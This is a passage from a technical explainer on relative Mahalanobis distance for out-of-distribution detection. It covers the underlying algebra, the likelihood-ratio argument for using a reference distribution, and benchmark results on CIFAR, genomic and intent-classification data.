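with mean 56.5 and standard deviation 15. The subtraction has cost some signal, since the gap between the two averages was 64 for MD. But the spread of the in-distribution scores has fallen from 45 to 1.4. Fewer than one pair in ten million would be in the wrong order, and the experiment compared only 40,000 pairs, so the 100% AUROC that Ren and colleagues report is what one should expect.

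The paper's appendix describes this result in two conflicting ways. The caption to the histograms correctly puts the OOD points at positive values and the in-distribution points around zero, which matches the calculation. The accompanying text says that the difference between an OOD point's log-densities under the class Gaussian and the pooled Gaussian is "nearly 0" because neither Gaussian fits. Neither fits well, but the class Gaussian fits far worse. An OOD point at 3 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean and only 2.9 from the overall mean. The difference in log-density is −½ RMD plus a constant, and the constant here is 1.4. This difference averages about 1.4 for in-distribution points and −27 for OOD points.

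### Where the cancellation is only partial

Directions are guaranteed to cancel exactly only when there are more feature dimensions than the class means can span. With 512 features, at least 503 directions cancel for CIFAR-10 and at least 413 for CIFAR-100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the vision transformer that Linderman and colleagues used has 768 features, so the class means can differ along all 768 directions and possibly none cancels exactly.

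That alone need not matter much. If the true class means coincide along some direction, their estimates will still differ a little. But with about 1,280 training images per class, β would be only about 0.0008, and the direction would keep less than a tenth of a percent of its weight. Dilution is harder to counter when the class means differ a little along every direction. If all the βⱼ were equal, RMD would scale down every direction by the same factor, and the noise would be as large relative to the useful part as before. RMD counters dilution to the extent that the βⱼ are uneven, and the number of classes only limits how many of them can be positive.

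On CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues computed RMD separately along each eigenvector of Σ and found that the later eigenvectors contributed nearly zero. Their contributions don't vanish entirely because the eigenvectors of Σ are generally not Fisher's directions, so the class means still differ slightly along many of them. The full RMD depends on at most 99 of Fisher's directions, and the terms along the others cancel exactly.

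Regularisation can also make the cancellation approximate. A covariance matrix with very small eigenvalues has an unstable inverse, or none, so implementations usually modify it before inverting it. Adding the same small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and Σ₀ doesn't affect the cancellation, because their difference is still B. But a common method mixes each matrix with an identity matrix scaled to that matrix's own average variance, which is larger for Σ₀. The two matrices then differ along every direction, and some of the shared noise no longer cancels. Linderman and colleagues avoid this by discarding directions with almost no overall variance before computing either distance.

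Software often divides by N − K to estimate Σ and by N − 1 to estimate Σ₀, where N is the number of training examples, so the shared terms don't cancel exactly. For CIFAR-100, about 0.2% of each shared squared z-score remains in the difference, which is negligible.

A larger change comes from taking square roots. *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification* (2022) defines RMD as the difference of the two unsquared distances, for a system that identifies which application produced a stream of network data. Algebra gives

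√MDₖ − √MD₀ = RMDₖ / (√MDₖ + √MD₀).

The sign is the same as before, but the shared directions remain in the denominator. This would hardly matter in the simulation, because their sum varies by only a few percent. But an OOD point whose shared sum was four times the usual size would get about half the usual score, so this version makes an input look more familiar when its shared features are more extreme.

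The same system uses pseudoinverses, which give zero weight to any direction without variance. If the class means differed along a direction with no variance within classes, that direction would contribute to MD₀ but not to MDₖ. Moving an input far out along it would then lower the input's score.

The cancellation depends on the shared covariance. Σ₀ contains the average of the class covariances, so if a detector fits a separate matrix to each class, the two distances no longer have the same within-class covariance in common. Linderman and colleagues found that the class covariances of ImageNet features differ by more than sampling error can explain. The algebra still holds, but the subtracted pattern of variation is an average that may fit individual classes poorly.

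### The lowest score lies beyond the class mean

MD is lowest at the class mean, where it is zero. RMD has its lowest value somewhere else. Completing the square in the contribution of a surviving direction gives

[βⱼ / (1 + βⱼ)] (yⱼ − cₖⱼ)² − mₖⱼ² / βⱼ, with cₖⱼ = mₖⱼ (1 + βⱼ) / βⱼ.

The point cₖⱼ lies on the same side of the overall mean as the class mean, but (1 + βⱼ)/βⱼ times as far from it. Moving an input outwards from the class mean raises both distances, but MD₀ rises faster at first. The input with the lowest possible score is therefore an exaggerated member of the class rather than an average one.

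How far out it lies depends on how well the features separate the classes. The table assumes two equally common classes that differ along one direction, and measures distances in within-class standard deviations. The last column gives the point on the far side that has the same score as the class mean.

| β | Factor (1 + β)/β | Lowest score, distance beyond the class mean | Same score as the class mean, distance beyond it |
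|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the simulation) | 17/16 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

For well-separated classes the shift is too small to matter. But when β is 0.25, an input four standard deviations beyond the class mean scores the same as the class mean, although its MD along that direction is 16. The score rises immediately as an input moves from the class mean towards the overall mean. RMD therefore gives higher scores to inputs between classes than to inputs equally far beyond them, and this difference grows as the classes move closer together.

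The score also has a lower bound but no upper bound. In this example the lower bound is −1 for every β. With more classes, the bound varies by class, and its average, weighted by class size, is minus the number of surviving directions. For CIFAR-100, that average is no lower than −99. An input far enough out along any surviving direction still gets a high score.

The shift should be smaller in networks fine-tuned on the training classes. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to increase the spread between classes while largely preserving the spread within them, which would make β larger. In a network with only general pretraining, β may be small in the directions that matter, and the shift there could be several standard deviations.

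## Why a reference distribution helps and which one to choose

The cancellation explains what the subtraction removes from the score. A second and older argument explains why one should compare an input with a reference at all:

1. An input's density under the training distribution does not show by itself whether the input came from another source.
2. If we know the densities of both sources, the best test between them is the ratio of the two densities.
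3. RMD is this ratio for two Gaussians, up to a factor and a constant.

The difficulty lies in applying the second step, because nobody who deploys a detector knows the density of the OOD inputs.

### Density under a single distribution

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, support the first step with a one-dimensional example. The training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD inputs follow one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, so they lie in the middle of the training data, where the density is highest. If their standard deviation is 0.1, a detector that flags low densities has an AUROC of about 6%, far worse than chance. *FLatS* (2023) gives the density ratios for the same case. The OOD density is ten times the training density at 0 and a negligible fraction of it at 1. A detector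 that uses the ratio flags the inputs near 0 and reaches an AUROC of about 94%.

Real images can behave in the same way. Zhang and Wischik cite an experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues with generative models, networks that assign a density, or likelihood, to a whole input. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a sign of an outlier, or rare value, but object that inputs from another source need not be outliers.

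Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Stretching part of the space lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the points of a distribution almost any densities, including the same density everywhere. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are close to black. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as the near-black ones, because the near-black colours fill a volume of colour space a thousand times larger. A density threshold therefore picks out only the dark grey pixels.

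A ratio of densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. RMD has this advantage only in part, because its Gaussians only approximate the true densities. Linear changes of coordinates leave both RMD and MD unchanged. After a nonlinear change, such as taking the logarithm of every feature, one has to refit the Gaussians, and the new ratio generally ranks inputs differently.

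### The best test between two known sources

The second step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose that inputs come in three kinds.

| Kind of input | Share of in-distribution inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| B | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 1 |

A detector is allowed to wrongly reject 15% of in-distribution inputs. Rejecting kind B, which has the highest ratio, uses the whole allowance and catches 85% of the OOD inputs. A detector that starts with whatever is rarest in the training data rejects kind C first, which uses a third of the allowance and catches 5% of the OOD inputs. It can then reject only two thirds of kind B, for a total of about 62%.

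According to the lemma, no detector can catch more OOD inputs than one based on the ratio at the same false-positive rate. The ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

Zhang and Wischik reach the same ranking through Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs is OOD and LR is the OOD density divided by the in-distribution density, the probability that a given input is OOD is

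1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α LR)).

This rises with LR for any α, so the share of OOD inputs affects where the threshold should be but not the order of the inputs.

### RMD as a ratio of two Gaussians

For the third step, subtract the logarithms of the two Gaussian densities:

log pₖ(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMDₖ(z) + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ).

The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by RMD is the same as ranking them by p₀/pₖ for the nearest class.

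RMD is an approximation because it uses only the largest class density, whereas the lemma uses the density of the training data as a whole, which is the average of the class densities if the classes are equally common. If one class density is much larger than the rest, the average is about the largest density divided by the number of classes, and this constant factor does not affect the ranking. If an input is equally close to all the classes, the average equals the largest density. RMD therefore gives inputs between classes a higher score than the exact ratio would, by at most 2 log 100, or about 9, for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

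### What plain MD assumes about OOD inputs

Plain MD also fits this scheme, as a ratio with a constant in place of the OOD density. If OOD inputs are spread uniformly with density c, the ratio is c/p(z), so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low density. This argument goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Järve, Haavel and Kull extend it in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), showing that density alone has the best possible AUROC if the OOD inputs are uniform. The uniform distribution must cover a bounded region, because a constant density over unlimited space would not integrate to one.

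Using MD without a reference therefore still assumes that OOD inputs are uniform in feature space. *FLatS* makes the same criticism of most distance-based detectors. The uniform assumption is also hard to interpret, because inputs that are uniform in feature space are generally not uniform as images or text.

Uniformity is sufficient for MD to be the best score but not necessary. The derivation by Järve and colleagues requires the ratio to depend only on the training density, and other OOD distributions can satisfy this. Suppose the reference has the same mean as a single training Gaussian and c times its variance in every direction. Then

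RMD = (1 − 1/c) MD,

and the subtraction does not change the order of any inputs. A reference has to differ from the training distribution in shape, and not only in size, to improve on MD. As c grows, the factor approaches 1 and RMD turns back into MD. An extremely broad reference is in effect Bishop's uniform one.

A better estimate of the training density does not seem to make a reference unnecessary. Järve and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a diffusion model, a flexible generative model that learns to remove noise from data, and trained it on the features of a small ResNet. Its likelihoods gave an AUROC of 73.1% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on the reverse pairing. Järve and colleagues consider the method competitive with leading detectors across a wider benchmark. In earlier experiments by Ren and colleagues, however, plain MD reached about 75% and 88% on the same two pairings.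 The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the Gaussian shape limited MD on near-OOD inputs.

### Background statistics in generative models

RMD is based on an earlier method for generative models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tried to detect DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never seen. They trained a generative model on sequences of 250 bases from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested it on sixty classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihoods barely separated the new classes from the old ones, with an AUROC of 62.6%.

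The likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the share of its bases that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and related groups tend to have similar values. An unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood from its GC-content alone. Similarly, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and images of digits are mostly black.

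Ren, Liu and colleagues model each input as two independent components. The background x_B has statistics common to many sources, and the semantic component x_S has the patterns specific to the training data. The likelihood is then a product, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), in which the first factor can outweigh the second. If a second model fits the background equally well but has not learned the specific patterns, then dividing by its likelihood removes the first factor:

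log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S).

They got such a background model by training the same kind of network on damaged copies of the training data. They made these copies by randomly choosing positions and changing the base or pixel value at each. This destroys specific patterns while keeping much of the overall composition. Changing 10% to 20% of the positions worked well in most of their experiments. They could also add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from memorising details.

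| Training set and test | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing vs handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known vs later-discovered bacteria | 62.6% | 75.5% |

These AUROCs are averages over ten training runs. On the genomes, the ratio was also roughly independent of GC-content, which supports the explanation as well as the method. In the two image tests, the uncorrected likelihoods rank most pairs in the wrong order, so these tests show that the correction works but exaggerate how much it usually helps. MD on classifier features already scored 94.2% on clothing vs digits, but only 52.5% on the genomes.

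Ren, Liu and colleagues did use some OOD data to choose the method's mutation rate and weight penalty. These inputs came from a different source than the test set, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the genomes. RMD needs no such tuning, and its pooled reference loses the distinctions between classes instead of the fine detail within each input.

### When OOD inputs do not come from the reference

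The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to one known alternative, but OOD inputs can come from anywhere. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for unknown physics, notes that no single test is the most powerful against a whole range of alternatives. Le Lan and Dinh raise this as a limitation of density ratios in general, since choosing a reference means making "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed".

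Write p for the training density, r for the reference density and q for the true density of the OOD inputs. The ideal score splits into two parts:

log(q/p) = log(r/p) + log(q/r).

A detector that uses the reference computes only the first part. It loses little if q/r is roughly constant over its inputs, but it can rank them badly if the OOD inputs are concentrated where the reference has little density.

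One reply is that every density score relies on such a guess, which for MD is the uniform distribution, so the useful comparison is between guesses. A reference fitted to real features at least reflects how features vary together, which a uniform density does not.

A broad reference can also help when OOD inputs could come from any of several sources. The detection rate averaged over those sources equals the detection rate for a single source that mixes them in equal parts, so the lemma applies to the mixture. The ratio to the mixture therefore detects the most OOD inputs on average, although it can still do poorly on any one source. This supports the choice in Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, which uses a large collection of web text meant to "approximately represent all domains" as the reference.

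It is less clear how well a reference works against sources it does not contain. Zhang and Wischik treat the references in the literature as proxies for the unknown OOD distribution and leave open which of them generalise. They cite a finding that real images from other sources make better proxies than altered training images, which they attribute to the real images overlapping more with the OOD test sets. If so, the advantage depends partly on the choice of test sets and may shrink on other kinds of input.

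An experiment by Ren, Liu and colleagues shows how little the lemma guarantees in such cases. They trained a classifier to tell intact training inputs from mutated ones. In theory, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities) estimate the same density ratio as their two generative models. Yet the classifier's AUROC was 45.5% on clothing vs digits and 63.5% on the genomes, compared with 99.4% and 75.5% for the generative models. The researchers suggest that features good for spotting mutations may not generalise to other OOD inputs. Handwritten digits resemble neither clothing nor mutated clothing, so the result depends on how each model extrapolates beyond its training data, which the lemma does not cover.

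### A pooled reference without OOD data

The objection is stronger for the pooled reference, which contains only training data. Taken literally, the lemma would give the best test for telling a member of one class from a random training input, which is not what a detector needs.

A perfect pooled reference would even make the score worse. If it fitted the training data exactly, its density would be the average of the class densities. For K equally common classes, the ratio would then be

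pₖ(z) / p₀(z) = K · P(k | z),

where P(k | z) is the probability of class k given the features. The score would measure only how clearly the input belongs to one class rather than another, much as the maximum softmax probability does. An input far from every class, but much less far from one of them, would look familiar.

The single Gaussian avoids this because it fits the data crudely, giving substantial density to the gaps between the separate clusters, where inputs from new classes might fall. The likelihood-ratio argument does apply if new classes are distributed like the known ones, since Σ₀ is then the covariance of an input from an unseen class. Without that assumption, the reason to use the pooled reference is that subtracting its distance cancels the directions that the classes share.

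Ren and colleagues also tested the subtraction with normalising flows instead of Gaussians. Normalising flows are networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps, so the density can still be computed exactly. The table compares both versions on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

| Density model | Class densities only | With the pooled reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
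| Gaussian | 74.91% | 81.01% | 6.10 points |
| Normalising flow | 76.10% | 78.34% | 2.24 points |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the idea works for other density models too, and the gain supports this. But the flow did better than the Gaussian before the subtraction and worse after it. One possible reason is that a more flexible pooled model comes closer to the average of the class densities and so gives the detector less information. Another is that the flows don't share parameters as the Gaussians share Σ, so their errors along the shared directions may not cancel. One pair of datasets is not enough to decide between these explanations, but the result suggests that a more accurate density model is not necessarily a better reference.

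### How broad the reference has to be

The reference must be at least as broad as the training distribution in every direction. Take one direction in which both have mean zero, with training variance s and reference variance r. An input at y contributes

y²/s − y²/r = y² (1/s − 1/r).

If r is larger than s, the contribution grows as the input moves away from the mean, as it should. If r is smaller, the contribution is negative and falls without limit. With a training variance of 4 and a reference variance of 1, an input at 10 gets

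RMD = 100/4 − 100/1 = 25 − 100 = −75.

The input lies five standard deviations from the training mean, but by its score it is more familiar than the mean itself, which scores 0. An input at 20 would score −300.

This result is correct if every input comes from one of these two Gaussians, because an input at 10 would then almost certainly come from the wider one, which is the training distribution. In Zhang and Wischik's example, which also has a broad training distribution and a narrow alternative, the ratio works well because the OOD inputs are concentrated near the mean. The ratio is unreliable for a detector that must also catch remote inputs from unknown sources.

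Equal variances are safe only if the means are also equal. If the means differ, a linear term remains after the quadratic terms cancel, and the score falls without limit as the input moves past the training mean, away from the reference mean.

The reference must be at least as broad as the training distribution in every direction, not only along each feature. In the earlier example, the two training features have variance 5 each and covariance 4. A reference with two uncorrelated features of variance 6 is broader in each feature. But along the diagonal on which both features rise together, the training variance is 9 and the reference variance is still 6, so the point (10, 10) has a score of 200/9 − 200/6, or about −11. To check every direction at once, one can rescale the feature space so that the training covariance becomes the identity matrix, then check that the smallest eigenvalue of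 the reference covariance in those coordinates is at least 1.

A pooled reference always meets the condition because Σ₀ = Σ + B, where B is the covariance of the class means, and their variance cannot be negative in any direction. Directions in which B adds no variance cancel completely, leaving no linear term.

A separate reference set can fail the condition even if its content is far more varied than the training data, because the condition depends on the variance of the features the network computes. A network trained on a narrow domain may have learned features that vary widely within that domain but hardly at all outside it. For example, the features of a chest X-ray network could vary strongly between lungs but stay almost constant across holiday photographs.

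The risk is greater if the training data have no class labels, because the reference must then be at least as broad as a single Gaussian fitted to all of the training data. With labels, the reference only has to be as broad as the within-class covariance.

Mixing training data into the reference set does not fully solve the problem. If the training data has variance 4 and the reference data has variance 1, with the same mean, a Gaussian fitted to equal parts of both has variance 2.5, and the input at 10 still scores 25 − 40 = −15. The variance reaches 4 only if the mixture consists entirely of training data. Le Lan and Dinh mention another option, a reference density that contains the training density as one component. If that component has weight ½, the reference density is at least half the training density everywhere, so twice the log-ratio of reference to training density is at least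 −2 log 2, or about −1.4. This limits how familiar a remote input can look, but the input at 10 would still score close to the minimum. An additional upper limit on plain MD would flag this input.

### Why zero is not the natural threshold

Ren, Luo and colleagues read a negative RMD as a sign that an input is relatively in-domain and a positive one as a sign that it is OOD. This would make sense if RMD were exactly the log-ratio of the densities, because the log-ratio is zero where the two densities are equal. But their derivation treats the determinant of the covariance matrix as part of a constant, and the constant differs between the two Gaussians. The densities are equal where

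RMD = log(det Σ_ref / det Σ),

with Σ_ref as the reference covariance. In coordinates that make both matrices diagonal, the right-hand side is the sum over all directions of the logarithm of the variance ratio. Small differences add up. If the reference variance is 1.1 times the training variance in each of 1,024 directions, the sum is 1,024 × log 1.1, or about 98.

With the same mean for both distributions, the scores in this example are as follows.

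| Inputs | RMD (mean ± SD) | Share above 0 | Share above 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training distribution | 93 ± 4.1 | 100% | about 14% |
| From the reference distribution | 102 ± 4.5 | 100% | about 86% |

A threshold of zero would reject every input, including the familiar ones. No score here can be negative, because every direction contributes either a positive amount or zero.

If the two means differ, scores for training inputs are lower because those inputs are further from the reference. This can bring a workable threshold close to zero, but only by coincidence. Even the point of equal density is the best threshold only if OOD inputs are as common as in-distribution ones and both kinds of error are equally bad. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, the threshold with the fewest errors would be higher by 2 log 99, or about 9. None of this affects AUROC or FPR95, but it matters when zero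 is used as a ready-made threshold.

### Pooled or separate

In a direction where the two means coincide, subtracting the reference distance multiplies the squared z-score by 1 − s/r, where s is the variance of the training data and r is the variance of the reference. This weight is about 0.09 at r = 1.1s and 0.99 at r = 100s. A useful reference therefore has about the same variance as the training data in directions that don't help detect OOD inputs, and a much larger variance in directions that do.

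| | Pooled reference | Separate reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data | None | A broad dataset to run through the network |
| Class labels | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Alternative to the training classes | A new class like the known ones | An input from a wider population |
| Directions that cancel | Those in which the class means coincide | Those in which both mean and variance match the training data |
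| Breadth condition | Always met | Has to be checked |

The choice often depends on whether the training data has labels. Without labels, or with a single class, the class Gaussian and the pooled Gaussian are identical, so RMD is zero for every input. Language models that write summaries or translations have no classes, so Ren, Luo and colleagues used web text for the reference distribution.

With a labelled training set, either a pooled reference or a separate reference set is possible, and the choice depends on how the OOD inputs are likely to differ from the training data. A separate set can preserve a direction that a pooled reference would cancel, provided that the set varies more along that direction than the training data do. For example, in a classifier of dog breeds, the features that distinguish dogs from furniture may be nearly constant across the breeds. A pooled reference gives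 these features little or no weight, while a reference set of general photographs could preserve them. But if the separate set varies more than the training data in directions that are irrelevant to detection, the score keeps noise that a pooled reference would have removed.

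## Results in image, genomic and text classifiers

Ren and colleagues used a pooled reference in all their 2021 experiments, because every training set had class labels. They compared RMD with plain MD and, where the network had a trained classifying layer, with the MSP baseline. Two of their four near-OOD tests were CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and the reverse. The third used the bacterial DNA from the earlier tests of likelihood ratios. The fourth used CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant labelled by the user's intent, with requests that match none of the known intents as OOD inputs.

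The image and genome tests used some networks trained from scratch on the in-distribution data. They also used unchanged features from networks pre-trained on large datasets. Most of these pre-trained networks were then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the in-distribution classes.

The pre-trained image networks were a vision transformer (ViT), a ResNet called BiT, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The text network was BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. For the genomes, Ren and colleagues pre-trained a BERT-style network themselves on unlabelled DNA from the benchmark.

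| Network | Test | MD | RMD | Gain in points | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained from scratch** | | | | | |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 6.10 | 80.14% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 1.22 | 89.27% |
| Convolutional network | Genomes | 53.10% | 68.98% | 15.88 | 66.53% |
| **Pre-trained only** | | | | | |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 12.72 | – |
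| ViT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 4.85 | – |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 3.23 | – |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 3.17 | – |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | 10.43 | – |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 83.57% | 91.19% | 7.62 | – |
| BERT type | Genomes | 48.46% | 60.36% | 11.90 | – |
| BERT | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | 16.50 | – |
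| **Fine-tuned** | | | | | |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | −1.33 | 92.30% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 98.82% | −1.05 | 99.50% |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 3.23 | 81.04% |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 94.57% | 94.94% | 0.37 | 85.65% |
| BERT type | Genomes | 55.87% | 72.04% | 16.17 | 72.02% |
| BERT | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | −0.30 | 96.99% |

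All values are AUROCs. Ren and colleagues give no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of about a point may be chance.

### Networks without fine-tuning

In the networks trained from scratch, plain MD did worse than MSP on all three tests, while RMD did better than MSP by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. RMD improved most over MD on the genomes, where MD was close to chance, but its score of 68.98% was still weak. The older likelihood ratio between two generative models had reached 75.5% on the same benchmark, although it required two extra models and some OOD data for tuning.

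The small gain on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 fits the earlier evidence that CIFAR-100 images also differ from CIFAR-10 images in directions that do not separate the CIFAR-10 classes. RMD removes those directions, so it loses some signal along with the noise.

RMD performed best in all eight tests with pre-trained networks that had no fine-tuning. On CLINC, it reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 25% to 8%. Dilution is a plausible reason for such large gains. A general-purpose language network has features for grammar, tone and many other things that vary between requests regardless of what the user wants, and these features add noise to MD. The class means still depend on the labels, but the network itself has never learned the classes.

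Pre-trained models may also have already seen the images used as OOD examples. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, question an ImageNet test with CLIP because nobody had verified that CLIP's training data excluded the OOD images. The same doubt applies to the CLIP results in the table. It weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between MD and RMD, since both methods use the same features.

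### Why the gain shrinks after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning improved plain MD so much on most tests that RMD had little left to correct. With the fine-tuned ViT, MD outperformed RMD on both image tests. The gap on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 was small in absolute terms, but RMD ranked 1.18% of the pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples in the wrong order, nine times as many as MD. MD also did slightly better on CLINC.

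One BiT result is doubtful. For CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues list the same values before and after fine-tuning, 81.37% for MD and 84.60% for RMD. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, because fine-tuning raised MD by almost eight points on the reverse pairing. One entry may be a copying error. They discuss 84.60% as a result without fine-tuning, so the error is more likely in the fine-tuned entry. That entry is also the only fine-tuned image result in which RMD leads MD by more than half a point.

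Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features discriminative and so removes the shared features that disrupted MD. They also suggest that pre-training followed by fine-tuning may produce features that already account for the background, which would make the explicit subtraction unnecessary.

The first conjecture cannot be literally true of the CIFAR-10 network. A ViT of this size has 768 features, so at least 759 directions remain shared between the ten classes after fine-tuning. Unless their variance falls to zero, they still count fully towards MD. Fine-tuning could nevertheless help MD in two ways:

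- It could move OOD inputs so far out along the discriminative directions that the noise from the others no longer matters.
- It could make OOD inputs deviate along the shared directions too, so that those directions carry signal.

If only the first happened, MD should do about as well as RMD but not better. MD does better with the ViT, which suggests the second. This evidence is weak because RMD also changes the weights of the directions it keeps.

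One could test this by splitting MD into two parts, one along the directions that separate the classes and one along the other directions, then measuring each part's AUROC before and after fine-tuning. If the other directions contain only noise, their AUROC should stay near 50%. If it rises well above 50%, fine-tuning has made those directions useful, and subtracting their part discards information. Repeating the measurement at several points during fine-tuning would show whether RMD's advantage shrinks as this AUROC rises.

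Training on labels alone does not seem to be enough. The Wide ResNet was also trained on CIFAR-100 labels, but RMD still gained six points there. RMD also kept a gain of 16 points with the fine-tuned genome network, which was pre-trained only on DNA from the benchmark. Broad pre-training may therefore be necessary for the effect, but the genome task differs from the others in too many ways to be sure.

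In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured neural collapse, a tendency late in training for each class's features to contract towards the class mean and for the classifier's weights to align with those means. Their index of misalignment was 0.85 to 1.27 in fine-tuned vision transformers, against 0.03 to 0.13 in convolutional networks trained from scratch. They conclude that the transformers "carry pretraining residuals", meaning variation left over from pretraining.

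This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning removes whatever is irrelevant to the new classes. However, the index does not measure how much noise the shared directions add to MD, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included plain MD but not RMD among the 22 scores they compared. They also found that discarding the directions of least overall variance improved plain MD in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, which is consistent with the dilution argument.

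### Detection during training

On genomic data, how well plain MD detected out-of-distribution inputs depended heavily on when training stopped. Ren and colleagues found that MD got worse as the convolutional network's classification accuracy improved.

| Training step | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | AUROC of MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 88.59% | 82.20% | 66.19% |
| 500,000 | 99.96% | 85.71% | 53.10% |

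RMD rose along with the accuracy and levelled off when the accuracy did. Its final 68.98% was also higher than MD's early peak.

In the fine-tuned genome network, MD showed the same decline, from an early peak of 77.49% to 55.87% at the end of training. RMD ended at 72.04%, below MD's peak, so stopping training at that peak and using MD would have given a better detector. Finding the peak would have required OOD examples, however, and the classifier was only 83.97% accurate on new data at that point, compared with 89.84% at the end. RMD's advantage here is that one can use the finished classifier without searching for a good stopping point.

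Ren and colleagues do not explain the decline, but overfitting is a possible cause. A network that has almost memorised its training sequences may cluster them more tightly than new sequences from the same classes. The covariance Σ would then understate how much new in-distribution inputs vary, and their distances would grow towards those of OOD inputs. The pooled covariance has the same error in the shared directions, so RMD cancels it. Consistent with this explanation, the fine-tuned network was no more accurate on its training data than on new data at the 77.49% peak. Comparing the spread of training and test features at each step would test the explanation directly.

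### Independent tests on CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark includes the relative distance under the name RMDS. Its near-OOD tests for each CIFAR dataset use the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. They also reserved separate OOD images for tuning, so no detector could be tuned on the test set.

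In these tests, RMD averaged an AUROC of 89.80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.03% for MSP. On CIFAR-100, RMD averaged 80.15% and MSP 80.27%, so the small lead over MSP that Ren and colleagues had found on that dataset did not recur in a wider test with different networks.

RMD detected far-OOD inputs better than MSP on CIFAR-10. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) followed the same protocol, averaging over three ResNet-18 models, and reports 92.20% for RMD and 90.73% for MSP. The lead was less than one percentage point on handwritten digits and house numbers, but more than two on textures and landscapes.

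Guo and colleagues tested both distances on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, again with 18-layer ResNets and three runs. They also included a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance from an input to individual training examples instead of to class means. In the table, "adjusted" refers to their modification of the covariance matrix. All values are AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet | Average |
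|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 79.48% | 80.71% | 54.60% | 60.31% | 68.78% |
| RMD | 88.26% | 90.29% | 77.69% | 82.60% | 84.71% |
| MD, adjusted | 84.73% | 86.54% | 71.72% | 76.34% | 79.83% |
| RMD, adjusted | 89.42% | 91.45% | 78.21% | 82.81% | 85.48% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.59% | 91.51% | 77.10% | 83.29% | 85.37% |

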